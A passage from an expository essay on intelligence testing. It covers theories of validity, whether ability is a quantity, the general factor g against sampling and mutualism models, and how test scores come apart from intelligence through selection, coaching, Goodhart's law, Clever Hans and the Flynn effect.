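With that repair, the causal account is the most convincing explanation of what it means for a test to measure something. It is much less useful for deciding what to do with a score, which is where Kane's approach is strongest. The causal account is also hard to apply to intelligence tests, because psychologists disagree about whether the general factor in the scores causes anything. People who do not say which account they are using can easily end up arguing about different questions. In a recent dispute over tests of how well people understand what others are thinking, *Points of contention in measure evaluation* traces part of the disagreement to the two sides' different concepts of validity.

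### Is ability a quantity?

Even if an intelligence test measures an ability, and differences in that ability cause most of the differences in scores, the ability might not come in amounts. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychologists assume attributes like ability are quantities, a factual claim they ought to test. Borsboom made a similar complaint about order. Total scores always rank people because numbers have an order, but this does not show that people can be ranked on the attribute itself.

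We can easily test whether lengths add up by laying two rods end to end and checking whether the combined length is the sum of the two. We can't combine two children's abilities this way. But in 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test indirectly whether attributes add up, using only the order of the results. In this invented example, three groups of children answer three questions, and the table gives the percentage of each group who got each question right.

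| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest group** | 55 | 70 | 80 |
| **Middle group** | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| **Weakest group** | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The stronger groups do better on every question, and the order of difficulty is the same for every group. So far this is consistent with ability being a quantity. The middle group does better on the hard question (35) than the weakest group does on the medium one (30), so the step from the weakest group to the middle one is larger than the step from a medium question to a hard one. Likewise, the strongest group does better on the medium question (70) than the middle group does on the easy one (65), so the step from the middle group to the strongest is larger than the step from an easy question to a medium one.

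If these steps are amounts that add up, the two steps in ability together must be larger than the two steps in difficulty. The strongest group should then do better on the hard question than the weakest group does on the easy one, but it scores 55 percent against the weakest group's 60. So we can't produce this table by giving each group an amount of ability and each question an amount of difficulty, then subtracting difficulty from ability.

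Real data are rarely so clear. With 100 children in each group, a difference of five points could easily be luck. Passing the test once would not prove much, because an attribute that is merely ordered could pass by chance, so researchers would need to repeat the test with many groups and questions.

Defenders of item response models say that they already test Michell's claim. These models relate a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest one, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed, if *p* is the chance of a correct answer, then:

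log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

If this equation is true, the percentages in a table like the one above must pass the test, except for chance variation. So if the model fits the answers badly, researchers have reason to doubt that ability and difficulty combine in this way.

Michell does not think a good fit is enough. The equation assumes that ability is a quantity, and a model that assumes only order may fit the same answers about as well. He also pointed out that if children never made a slip or a lucky guess, each child would get every question right up to a certain difficulty and every harder one wrong, so the answers would show only the order of the children and the questions. Oddly, then, the sizes of the gaps, and so the equal units, come entirely from how often people give unexpected answers, together with an assumption about how such answers arise. A defender can reply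 that the chance of success may be part of what it is to have an ability, in which case unexpected answers are not just noise. That may be true, but it also needs evidence, and a good fit to the answers does not provide it.

Kane also doubts that such a model adds much meaning to a score. In his view, researchers with no strong theory choose among item response models by preference or by fit, and the resulting scale still depends on the particular tasks in the test.

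Researchers can test more modest assumptions. Arias's team checked whether choosing a higher answer on the rating scale consistently went with having more of the supposed trait. It did for extraversion but not for the invented adjectives. The extraversion result gives some support to treating those answers as ordered, but it falls well short of showing that extraversion is a quantity.

### Plausible correlations

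Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, worry instead that researchers who check their tests rarely think hard enough about what the construct is. They study measures of well-being, and they think construct validation is sound in principle. Under this method, a measure is valid to the extent that it fits with everything else we know about what it measures. But in practice, they argue, researchers are "theory avoidant" and rely on statistics for questions that statistics cannot settle.

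One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-question questionnaire. A single factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance in the answers. As further evidence, the scale's developers reported that the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated at 0.43 with interview ratings of how active they were and how far they directed their own learning. This correlation was adequate by the standards of the field, but someone who thinks that a contented, idle old age is a good one might not have expected any correlation.

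Alexandrova and Haybron imagine two measures of well-being that both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, but one correlates more with money and the other more with relationships. Researchers could call both patterns plausible and both measures valid, although one may be badly wrong. Real measures have differed in a similar way. People's evaluations of their lives as a whole follow material prosperity more closely, while their reports of their feelings more closely follow things like whether others treated them with respect and whether they had friends to count on. Some researchers have preferred life evaluations because they are more sensitive to circumstances like income. But if well-being consists in feeling good, it may not depend much on income.

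Researchers can't avoid this problem by deciding in advance all the correlations a valid test should show. Alexandrova and Haybron admit that anyone who already knew exactly how well-being is related to money would have less need to measure it. They advise researchers to think harder about what well-being is, ideally before testing the questionnaire, and to count philosophical arguments as evidence.

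Intelligence is less obviously a matter for moral philosophy, but the same thing can happen with intelligence tests. Suppose one test correlates at 0.60 with school marks and 0.30 with skill at repairing radios, while another correlates at 0.30 with school marks and 0.60 with radio repair. Psychologists could defend either pattern as what they would expect from an intelligence test. To choose between the tests, they would have to decide how much intelligence ought to matter for schoolwork and how much for repairing radios. They could not settle that by collecting more correlations of the same kind.

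## Do intelligence tests all measure one thing?

The choice between those two tests would matter less if both depended mainly on the same ability. There is some reason to think they do, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They have confirmed it many times but have argued for more than a century about what explains it.

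### Latin, French and musical pitch

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared boys' ranks in four subjects at an English preparatory school with how finely they could tell two musical tones apart. He also had a ranking of their musical ability. He excluded the boys who were not taking music lessons, leaving 22.

| School subject | Correlation with telling tones apart | Correlation with musical ability |
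|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The four subjects correlated with one another at 0.71 on average. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with each of them than with telling tones apart (0.40).

Spearman tested how well 24 children at a village school could distinguish sounds, lights and weights, and compared their scores with three people's judgments of their intelligence. The average correlation between scores and judgments was only 0.38. But the judges' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the scores for the three senses at 0.25. Correcting for this imperfect agreement gave 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or 1.02. Spearman concluded that what the judgments had in common was also what the senses had in common. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the result shows how rough such a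 correction is with 24 children.

Spearman attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now call the general factor g, and many of them have forgotten that Spearman allowed for more than one function.

The pattern also appears in much larger samples. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, researchers have found it in many cultures and populations. In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) studied 38,824 British adults and reported that g typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in test performance. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports a figure of 38.9 percent for 76,783 people who took four short tests.

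These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Researchers often compute g as the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. Even if four tests did not correlate at all, it would capture 25 percent. If it captures 38.9 percent and the four tests all correlate equally, the correlation between any two is only about 0.19.

### One factor and three correlations

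Spearman's explanation fits in one line:

test score = loading × g + specific part

Scores and g are measured in standard deviations from the average. The specific part covers luck and any skill that only this test requires. Suppose the loadings for the girl's test are 0.8 for explaining words, 0.7 for completing patterns and 0.6 for repeating digits. A child whose g is one standard deviation above average should then score 0.8 standard deviations above average on words and 0.7 on patterns.

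The specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Words and patterns correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, words and digits at 0.48, and patterns and digits at 0.42.

Three tests can't do much to refute this model, because there are three loadings to choose and only three correlations to match. A fourth test adds one loading and three correlations. If its loading is 0.5, it must correlate at 0.40 with words, 0.35 with patterns and 0.30 with digits. Someone can check the model without knowing the loadings by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. The product should be the same for all three possible splits, and here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

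Spearman's data on schoolboys allow a similar check. If g explains all the correlations, dividing a subject's correlation with telling tones apart by its correlation with music should give the same number for every subject. The results are 1.05 for classics, 1.14 for French, 1.06 for English and 0.88 for mathematics, which are fairly close. But with 22 boys, an observed correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.77, so the data would have fitted many other models too.

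Buchanan and colleagues found loadings from 0.28 to 0.73. Two tests at the top of that range would correlate at about 0.53, and two at the bottom at about 0.08. So nearly all mental tests correlate with each other, but some do so very weakly.

### Narrow, broad and general abilities

Similar tests usually correlate more strongly than they would if they shared only g, as Spearman himself noticed. After correction, what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common. If each pair had shared only g, the correlation should have been 1.

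The standard modern solution is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words, are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, which include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallized ability (using acquired knowledge), short-term memory and processing speed. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* describes g as the third and highest level. The girl's twenty words mainly test crystallized ability, her patterns fluid reasoning, and her digits short-term memory.

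In this model, g affects a test through a broad ability. Suppose two tests of word knowledge both load 0.8 on crystallized ability, which loads 0.7 on g. The tests will correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). Each loads 0.56 on g (0.8 × 0.7), so g alone would give them a correlation of 0.31 (0.56 × 0.56).

The three men disagreed about the top level. Carroll thought that g was real, while Horn accepted the broad abilities but rejected g. One reason to side with Horn is that fluid reasoning peaks in early adulthood, while crystallized ability tends to keep improving. If g alone determined both, they should rise and fall together.

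Calculating a general factor doesn't settle the disagreement. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, the first principal component always gives them all positive weights. This follows from a theorem about tables of positive numbers, so the positive weights add no evidence for a common cause beyond the correlations themselves.

### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed that the same correlations could arise without any general factor. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) describes how he and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys to produce scores on ten imaginary tests. Of these dice, 109 counted toward only one test each, and the other 36 counted toward several, but never more than five. For example, one test was the total of 20 dice and another the total of 21. They had five dice in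 common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

No single factor was common to all ten tests, but the scores still passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson calculated that researchers would have to test more than a thousand boys to distinguish his correlations from those that a real general factor would produce. He wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of g was still "an entirely open question".

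Thomson had carefully chosen which dice the tests would share, and Spearman, in reply, compared the result to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson later chose the shared dice at random. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, follows the theory to its mature form, in which the mind contains many small, independent elements that Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, which all vary equally from person to person and simply add up. If the word test uses 640 of them and the pattern test uses 490, we would expect the tests to share about 314 (0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000). The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 640 × 490, which gives 314 / 560, or 0.56. In general, the expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two proportions, here 0.64 and 0.49.

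| Pair of tests | One general factor | Random shares of many elements |
|---|---|---|
| Words and patterns | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| Words and digits | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| Patterns and digits | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |

The two models give identical correlations, so correlations alone cannot distinguish them. Testing more children or adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

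Tredoux, who takes Spearman's side, thinks Thomson tacitly reintroduced g. If any element can contribute to any test, then each element is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". Tredoux also points out that Thomson had to assume how much of the mind each test uses, rather than leaving it to chance, and that these shares serve the same function as Spearman's loadings.

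This objection is partly right. If we add up all 1,000 elements for each child, the word test will correlate with the total at √0.64, or 0.8, the same as its loading on g. So the random version does contain something that behaves like g, but it is only a total, and two children can have the same total with quite different elements. The objection also doesn't apply to the 1916 dice, because none of them counted toward more than half the tests.

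The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised objections based on evidence. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forward and repeating them backward seem closely related but correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare the rest, although damage to widely shared elements should weaken many abilities at once. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, reply that it is unclear how well these findings hold up. They add that some kind of overlap is hard to avoid, since it seems impossible to write a test that draws on only one ability.

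### A shared bottleneck

Thomson never committed to a view of what his elements were. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway were more specific in 2016, when they proposed process overlap theory. They divide the processes behind test performance into specific ones, such as those for handling words or shapes, and executive ones, such as staying focused on a goal and ignoring distractions. Many different tests draw on executive processes, but no single executive process has to be involved in every test.

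Thomson's elements add up, so strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, executive processes act more like a bottleneck. Suppose children solve a vocabulary problem only if they stay focused and know the word. Those who know 90 percent of the words will solve 81 percent of the problems if they stay focused 90 percent of the time, but only 45 percent if they stay focused half the time. Children with weak attention will do badly on tests of words, patterns and digits alike.

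The theory implies that tests should correlate more strongly among people with low scores, whose attention limits them on every test, than among people with high scores, and researchers have generally found this. The theory also explains why reading several sentences and remembering the last word of each predicts reasoning better than remembering a list of words. The sentence task requires people to remember words while they read. However, a believer in g can accommodate both findings by saying that g matters less at high levels and that the sentence task has a higher loading on g.

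### Abilities that help one another grow

Both sampling theories explain the correlations by what tests share at the moment someone takes them. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that the correlations instead develop during childhood because abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory finds it easier to learn strategies, and good strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology. A lake with clean water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish. Each of these can support the others, so biologists don't need a general "lake factor" to explain why they occur together.

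Their model, which they adapted from equations for animal populations, describes how quickly each ability grows:

d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*) + *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the current level of one ability, such as vocabulary, and *a<sub>i</sub>* sets how fast it grows. *K<sub>i</sub>* is the limit it would reach without help from other abilities, which depends on the child's biology and, in a later version, also on her environment. The first part of the equation makes the ability grow quickly at first and then level off. The second part adds up the help from all the other abilities, and *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the help from ability *j*.

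Growth stops when:

*x<sub>i</sub>* = *K<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus a fraction of every other ability. Suppose a child has 16 abilities, all with a limit of 3, and every *M* is 0.05. Each ability will reach 12, because 3 + (15 × 0.05 × 12) = 12. If another child differs only in having a vocabulary limit of 4, her vocabulary will reach about 13.1. Her other 15 abilities will also be slightly higher than the first child's, at about 12.2.

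The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, using these strengths and drawing each person's limits independently. Although the limits were uncorrelated, the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The result was much the same when a few influences were harmful. When the abilities formed four groups and helped each other more within groups than between them, the simulation produced four broad factors with a general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model.

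So this model has no g either, and its simplest form also produces exactly the correlations of a one-factor model. One simulated person might do well because of unusually high limits for memory, and another because of unusually high limits for language.

### Evidence from children, genes and brains

Researchers cannot separate these explanations with a single round of testing. The clearest evidence would come from changing one ability and measuring the effect on the others. If g causes the correlations, teaching children more words should not improve their reasoning. Under mutualism it should, but perhaps not by much. In the example above, the other abilities each gained only about a sixth as much as vocabulary did. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities. They noted that their model needs only weak influences, but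 this also makes it hard to refute with a training study of ordinary size.

Another approach is to follow people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) tested vocabulary and reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the data much better than either a model in which g drives both abilities or one based on Cattell's investment theory, in which people use fluid reasoning to acquire knowledge but not the reverse.

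Measurement error could explain some of this. Suppose nobody's abilities change, true vocabulary and true reasoning correlate at 0.50, and both tests have a reliability of 0.90, about what Kievit and colleagues report. Of two people with the same first reasoning score, the one with the better vocabulary was probably a little unlucky on the reasoning test, so will probably do better next time. Each standard deviation of vocabulary would predict an apparent gain of about 0.06 standard deviations in reasoning. The study also had only two tests and two rounds of testing, and it compared mutualism with a simple version of g.

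Later work has found similar patterns. *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a three-year study of elementary school students in which gains in learning associations predicted later gains in reasoning, and vice versa. In a talk comparing g with mutualism, Hofman (2024) concluded that such mutual influences are needed to explain the data, but that g might still explain some of the remaining correlation.

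In 1949, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between people's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. Hedrih (2025), in *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds*, described a twin study in which infants' scores predicted adult ability only weakly. The mutualism model implies this, because in the model abilities start out unrelated and their eventual levels depend on their limits. But tests for infants can't ask about words or patterns, so they may measure something else. Gilles Gignac objected that g is about as strong in three-year-olds as in older children, even though mutualism should have had less time to work by that age. Van der Maas and Kan replied that Gignac's main premise is wrong. This dispute would be easier to judge if the model specified how many years the growth should take.

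Genetic studies have found both influences shared across cognitive tests and influences specific to particular tests. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* examined 12 tests and found that a general genetic factor accounted for 46.8 percent of the genetic variance on average. The tests' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Either g or mutualism could produce such a factor. Under mutualism, a gene that raised only a child's limit for vocabulary would also raise her other abilities a little, and so would appear to be a gene for general ability.

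Nobody has found a single part of the brain that could be g. Buchanan and colleagues mapped the connections among 85 brain regions and found links with g in every lobe. On one measure, 72 of the regions had a significant link. The links were small. Measures of the whole network based on the number of traced connections had a typical standardized association of 0.18 with g, and much of that may reflect brain size. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) also found that g involves many networks, along with weak, long-range connections and an efficient overall layout. But Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, describes research in which such whole-brain measures failed to predict g, while the connections of particular regions did better.

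These results are evidence against a "g center" in the brain, though few defenders of g now expect to find one. They don't rule out a property that affects the whole brain, such as how quickly or reliably nerve cells send signals. Researchers have proposed candidates including brain size, processing speed and working memory, but none is generally accepted.

### The best case for a causal g

A defender of g can say that the theory has had many chances to fail and has not. Psychologists have invented hundreds of mental tests for different purposes, and they could easily have found a large group whose scores were unrelated to the rest. Tredoux notes that vocabulary tests and abstract pattern puzzles both load heavily on g, although vocabulary depends on years of learning, the puzzles require almost none, and knowing more words does not obviously help anyone work out which piece is missing from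 a pattern.

The choice of tests also seems to matter little, since Buchanan and colleagues report that people's ranking on g is largely the same whichever set is used. In the study of 76,783 people, researchers swapped some of the four tests for others, and the new estimates of g correlated with the original at 0.80 or more. We would expect this if the tests were imperfect measures of one thing. The same factor predicts education, job performance, health and how long people live.

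Defenders of g can also object that the rival theories are too flexible. With 16 abilities, the mutualism model has 240 possible influences of one ability on another. Researchers can't estimate them all from ordinary test scores without further assumptions, and can adjust them to fit many patterns. g is a simpler explanation. Nobody knows what g is, but Spearman pointed out in 1904 that scientists had measured electricity precisely without knowing its real nature.

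This is a respectable case, but most of its evidence also fits the other theories. If two sets of tests each draw at random on 90 percent of Thomson's elements, their totals will correlate at 0.90 without a common cause. A total of separate things can also predict how long people live, as a family's wealth does. General factors are also common outside intelligence testing. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a review in which a general factor accounted for 41 to 64 percent of the variance in ability tests and 40 to 50 percent in personality measures. Few people would infer from the personality result that being sociable and being tidy have a single cause.

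A rise in average scores did not necessarily mean a rise in g. Scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the tests became less closely correlated, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*.

The strongest remaining advantage of g is its simplicity, but this matters less because researchers have looked for its cause for a century without agreeing on one. A mixture of causes is probably the most likely explanation. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed one in 2017, in which abilities strengthen one another, tests overlap, people who do well early get better training, and a few central processes such as working memory influence many others. If one of those processes influenced enough of the others, it would differ little from g.

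### A thermometer or an economic index

The dispute affects what the girl's score of 110 represents. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of several mediocre thermometers read in different places. Their readings rise and fall together because temperature affects them all, and a factor analysis would recover the temperature. In a formative model, the construct is an index computed from the scores, as economists compute an index from the results of many companies. The index falls when the companies do badly, but it doesn't make them do badly. Spearman's theory treats g as reflective, but if the mutualism or sampling account is correct, g is formative.

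Suppose the girl scores 120 for words, 105 for patterns and 105 for digits, and a classmate scores 100, 115 and 115. Both average 110. Counting words twice raises the girl's average to 112.5 and lowers the classmate's to 107.5. On the reflective reading, one of these weightings gives a better estimate of each child's g, and we could in principle find out which. On the formative reading, the two weightings define different indexes. We can ask which better predicts marks in the harder class, but not which is closer to the children's real intelligence.

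Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, used this contrast to defend Boring's slogan. If mutualism is true, they argued, no single variable lies behind the scores. A child's score on g is just a weighted total, and intelligence, as an index, is whatever the tests measure. Adding more tests would improve the estimate of a reflective g, but it can change what an index measures. With an index, no set of tests or weights is uniquely correct, so testers have to choose them for practical reasons, such as how well the total predicts success at school or work. They may choose differently when society comes to value a new skill.

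They accept that even the number of books someone owns "might very well be included" in an index, if books are part of the environment that helps abilities strengthen one another. They also expect the search for a gene or brain area for g to fail, just as there is no gene for health in general. Working memory, by contrast, may well depend on particular brain processes that researchers can identify.

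In "Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously," van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept Boring's slogan because they doubt that there is a common factor, though Boring himself believed in one. Their conclusion therefore depends on mutualism, or something like it, being true. If a causal g exists, intelligence tests can mismeasure it.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom are not sure that an index should be called a measurement. A thermometer responds to a temperature that already exists, whereas testers calculate an index from the test scores. An index therefore can't meet the condition for validity that Borsboom had set ten years earlier, which requires the attribute being measured to cause the scores. For this reason, they offer the slogan "intelligence is what the intelligence test measures" only to people who insist on keeping the word "measurement".

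They are right that an index does not cause the scores, but a test can still measure the index inaccurately. Suppose psychologists agreed on a list of 16 abilities and defined intelligence as their total. The girl would have a total whether or not anyone tested her. Her test covers perhaps three of the abilities, so it could be badly wrong about that total, just as a price index covering only three shops can misstate the cost of living. But psychologists would still have to decide which abilities to include and how much each should count. Two groups that decided differently could both measure their totals accurately and disagree about whether the girl is more intelligent than her classmate.

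## When does a proxy come apart from what it stands for?

Even if psychologists agreed on which abilities make up intelligence and how much each should count, a test that had worked well could still mislead them. A correlation between a proxy and its target comes from one group of people, who took the test at a certain time and had certain reasons to do well. It may not hold for the next group.

### Choosing the highest scorers

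Suppose a test correlates at 0.6 with intelligence, and a program for gifted children picks those who score 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean. Assume that scores and intelligence are jointly normal, so that both follow bell curves and a straight line with even scatter relates them. Then:

average intelligence of those chosen = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean

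If we put intelligence on the same scale as the scores, these children average 127 in intelligence, with a standard deviation of 12 points (15 × √(1 − 0.36)). Only about one in 15 of them has an intelligence of 145 or above.

The test works as well as it did before. But a child can score 145 by being very able, by being lucky, or by being good at something the test rewards that isn't part of intelligence. Most children who score that high have had some help from luck or these other skills. The gap between score and intelligence therefore grows as a program becomes more selective. Children who score 115 average 109 in intelligence, a gap of 6 points, and the gap at 145 is 18 points.

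The problem can be worse if the errors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records a score of 145 for one child in every thousand, chosen at random. The overall correlation would still round to 0.60, so nobody would notice the errors in a study of the whole group. But only about 1.35 children in a thousand would score 145 or above without the clerk's mistake, so more than two-fifths of the children recorded at 145 or above would be there by mistake. Their average intelligence would drop from about 130 to about 117.

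### Rewarding the score

Rewarding high scores changes people's behavior, while only choosing the highest scorers does not. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed what became known as Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it to control something. Donald Campbell, who had devised the tables of traits and methods with Fiske, proposed a similar law for social statistics in the same decade. He added that relying on a statistic in this way also distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a company in Texarkana was to be paid according to schoolchildren's achievement scores, and it taught them the answers to particular test questions. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

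Coaching raises test scores somewhat. In 1984, James Kulik and colleagues combined 38 studies of coaching and found that it raised scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. On other aptitude and intelligence tests, the average gain was 0.43 standard deviations, or about 6.5 IQ points.

A gain of this size can matter a great deal near a cutoff. Suppose that half of a large group of children, picked at random, gain 6.5 points from coaching without becoming more intelligent. The correlation between scores and intelligence in the whole group would fall only from 0.60 to 0.59. But if a school admitted everyone who scored at least 130, about 72 percent of the children it admitted would have been coached.

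Whole countries may respond to a test in this way. In *Psychology's atomic bomb*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2017) discuss reports that governments have changed their school curricula because of results in PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds. PISA's makers choose questions partly because the answers tend to correlate with one another. Borsboom and Wijsen worry that a country that teaches toward PISA will narrow its curriculum to match and lose subjects where results happen to correlate less with the rest.

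A rise in pupils' test scores after coaching counts against the test only if their schoolwork does not also improve. Cronbach and Meehl credit this distinction to Harold Gulliksen, an expert on test theory.

A child who has never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet may gain several points from an hour's practice without getting any better at schoolwork. Under Gulliksen's distinction, this gain rightly counts against the test, because her first score partly reflected her unfamiliarity with the format. But her second score is probably more accurate, so giving every child the same practice could improve the test.

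Schooling is a harder case. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Some of these studies compared children schooled just before and just after a law lengthened compulsory schooling, so the gain cannot simply reflect brighter children choosing to stay on.

More schooling generally improves schoolwork as well as IQ scores, but this is weak support for the tests because school itself prepares children for them. Teachers explain words, set arithmetic problems and get children used to sitting still and answering questions, all of which could help with an IQ test whether or not it made them more intelligent. In 2015, Ritchie and two colleagues studied people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of different tests at about 70. Education was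 linked to better scores on particular tests, but the data gave little sign that it had raised g, or general ability. On that evidence, the effect of schooling supports the tests as measures of particular skills more than it supports the total score as a measure of g.

### Clever Hans

A proxy can also depend on something nobody has noticed. In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery in 1904, and Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was not there.

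Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. In one test, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, but only about one time in ten when nobody did. He also did badly when he wore blinders that kept him from seeing the questioner.

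Pfungst eventually saw that Hans was responding to people's movements. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by playing the horse himself. He asked people to think of a number, tapped until he saw the movement, and usually got the number right.

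Before these experiments, Hans's taps would have passed several of the usual checks. They were consistent and matched the correct answers across different questioners and kinds of problem. More trials of the same kind would not have shown whether Hans was working out the answer or responding to the questioner's head movement, because the two always occurred together, so Pfungst had to separate them.

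Cues of this kind are a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and they also occur in tests for people. Cronbach and Meehl mention tests of "empathy" in which a judge watched someone briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general. For instance, a judge who expected everyone to give the most common answers could often be right without noticing anything about the person he watched. Sometimes a suspected source of irrelevant variance turns out to have little effect. Researchers checked whether a test of mechanical comprehension depended heavily on knowledge of particular topics, such as gears, and found that it did not.

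### A century of rising scores

The meaning of a score can change over time even if nobody coaches the children or gives them cues. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who first documented it systematically in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combined results from 271 samples in 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people from 1909 to 2013.

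| Kind of test | Gain per year, in IQ points | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.41 | 12.3 |
| Spatial ability | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| Full IQ test | 0.28 | 8.4 |
| Crystallized ability | 0.21 | 6.3 |

Test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so current scores alone don't show the rise. If the makers of the girl's test last did this 20 years ago, and scores have since risen at the full-test rate, her 110 would be about 104 compared with today's twelve-year-olds.

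The gains are hard to interpret as gains in intelligence. At 0.28 points a year, the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013. Few people believe that half the population of 1909 was as limited as someone who scores 71 today. Flynn made the same point about Dutch recruits, whose scores rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. He argued that if this had been a gain in intelligence, the Netherlands should have been experiencing an obvious cultural renaissance.

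More recently, scores in several countries have leveled off or fallen. In *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1.5 million Danish men who appeared before draft boards, where the test questions had not changed since 1957. With the average for men born in 1940 set at 100, the average reached an estimated 108.9 for men born in 1980 and then declined. Complete scores were not available for men born from 1959 to 1986, so their averages are estimates. Among men born in the 1990s, much of the decline was a sudden drop of 1.0 point that coincided with a switch from paper to computers. The switch alone may have caused this part of the decline.

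Hegelund and colleagues also looked for possible causes of the earlier rise. For men born between 1940 and 1980, the average IQ of each birth year correlated at 0.99 with average years of education and at 0.97 with average height. But among individual men, height correlated with IQ at only 0.26. Average height therefore predicted almost exactly which birth years would score best, even though a man's height was a poor guide to whether he would outscore another man. Hegelund and colleagues warn that such correlations don't establish causes, since many things changed steadily over those forty years.

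In Norway, IQ scores rose and then began to fall with men born after 1975. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) reports that both trends also appear among brothers with the same two parents, which rules out a genetic explanation. Something in the brothers' surroundings must have changed, but it could have affected how well they thought or only how used they were to test questions.

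### Equal ability, equal expected score

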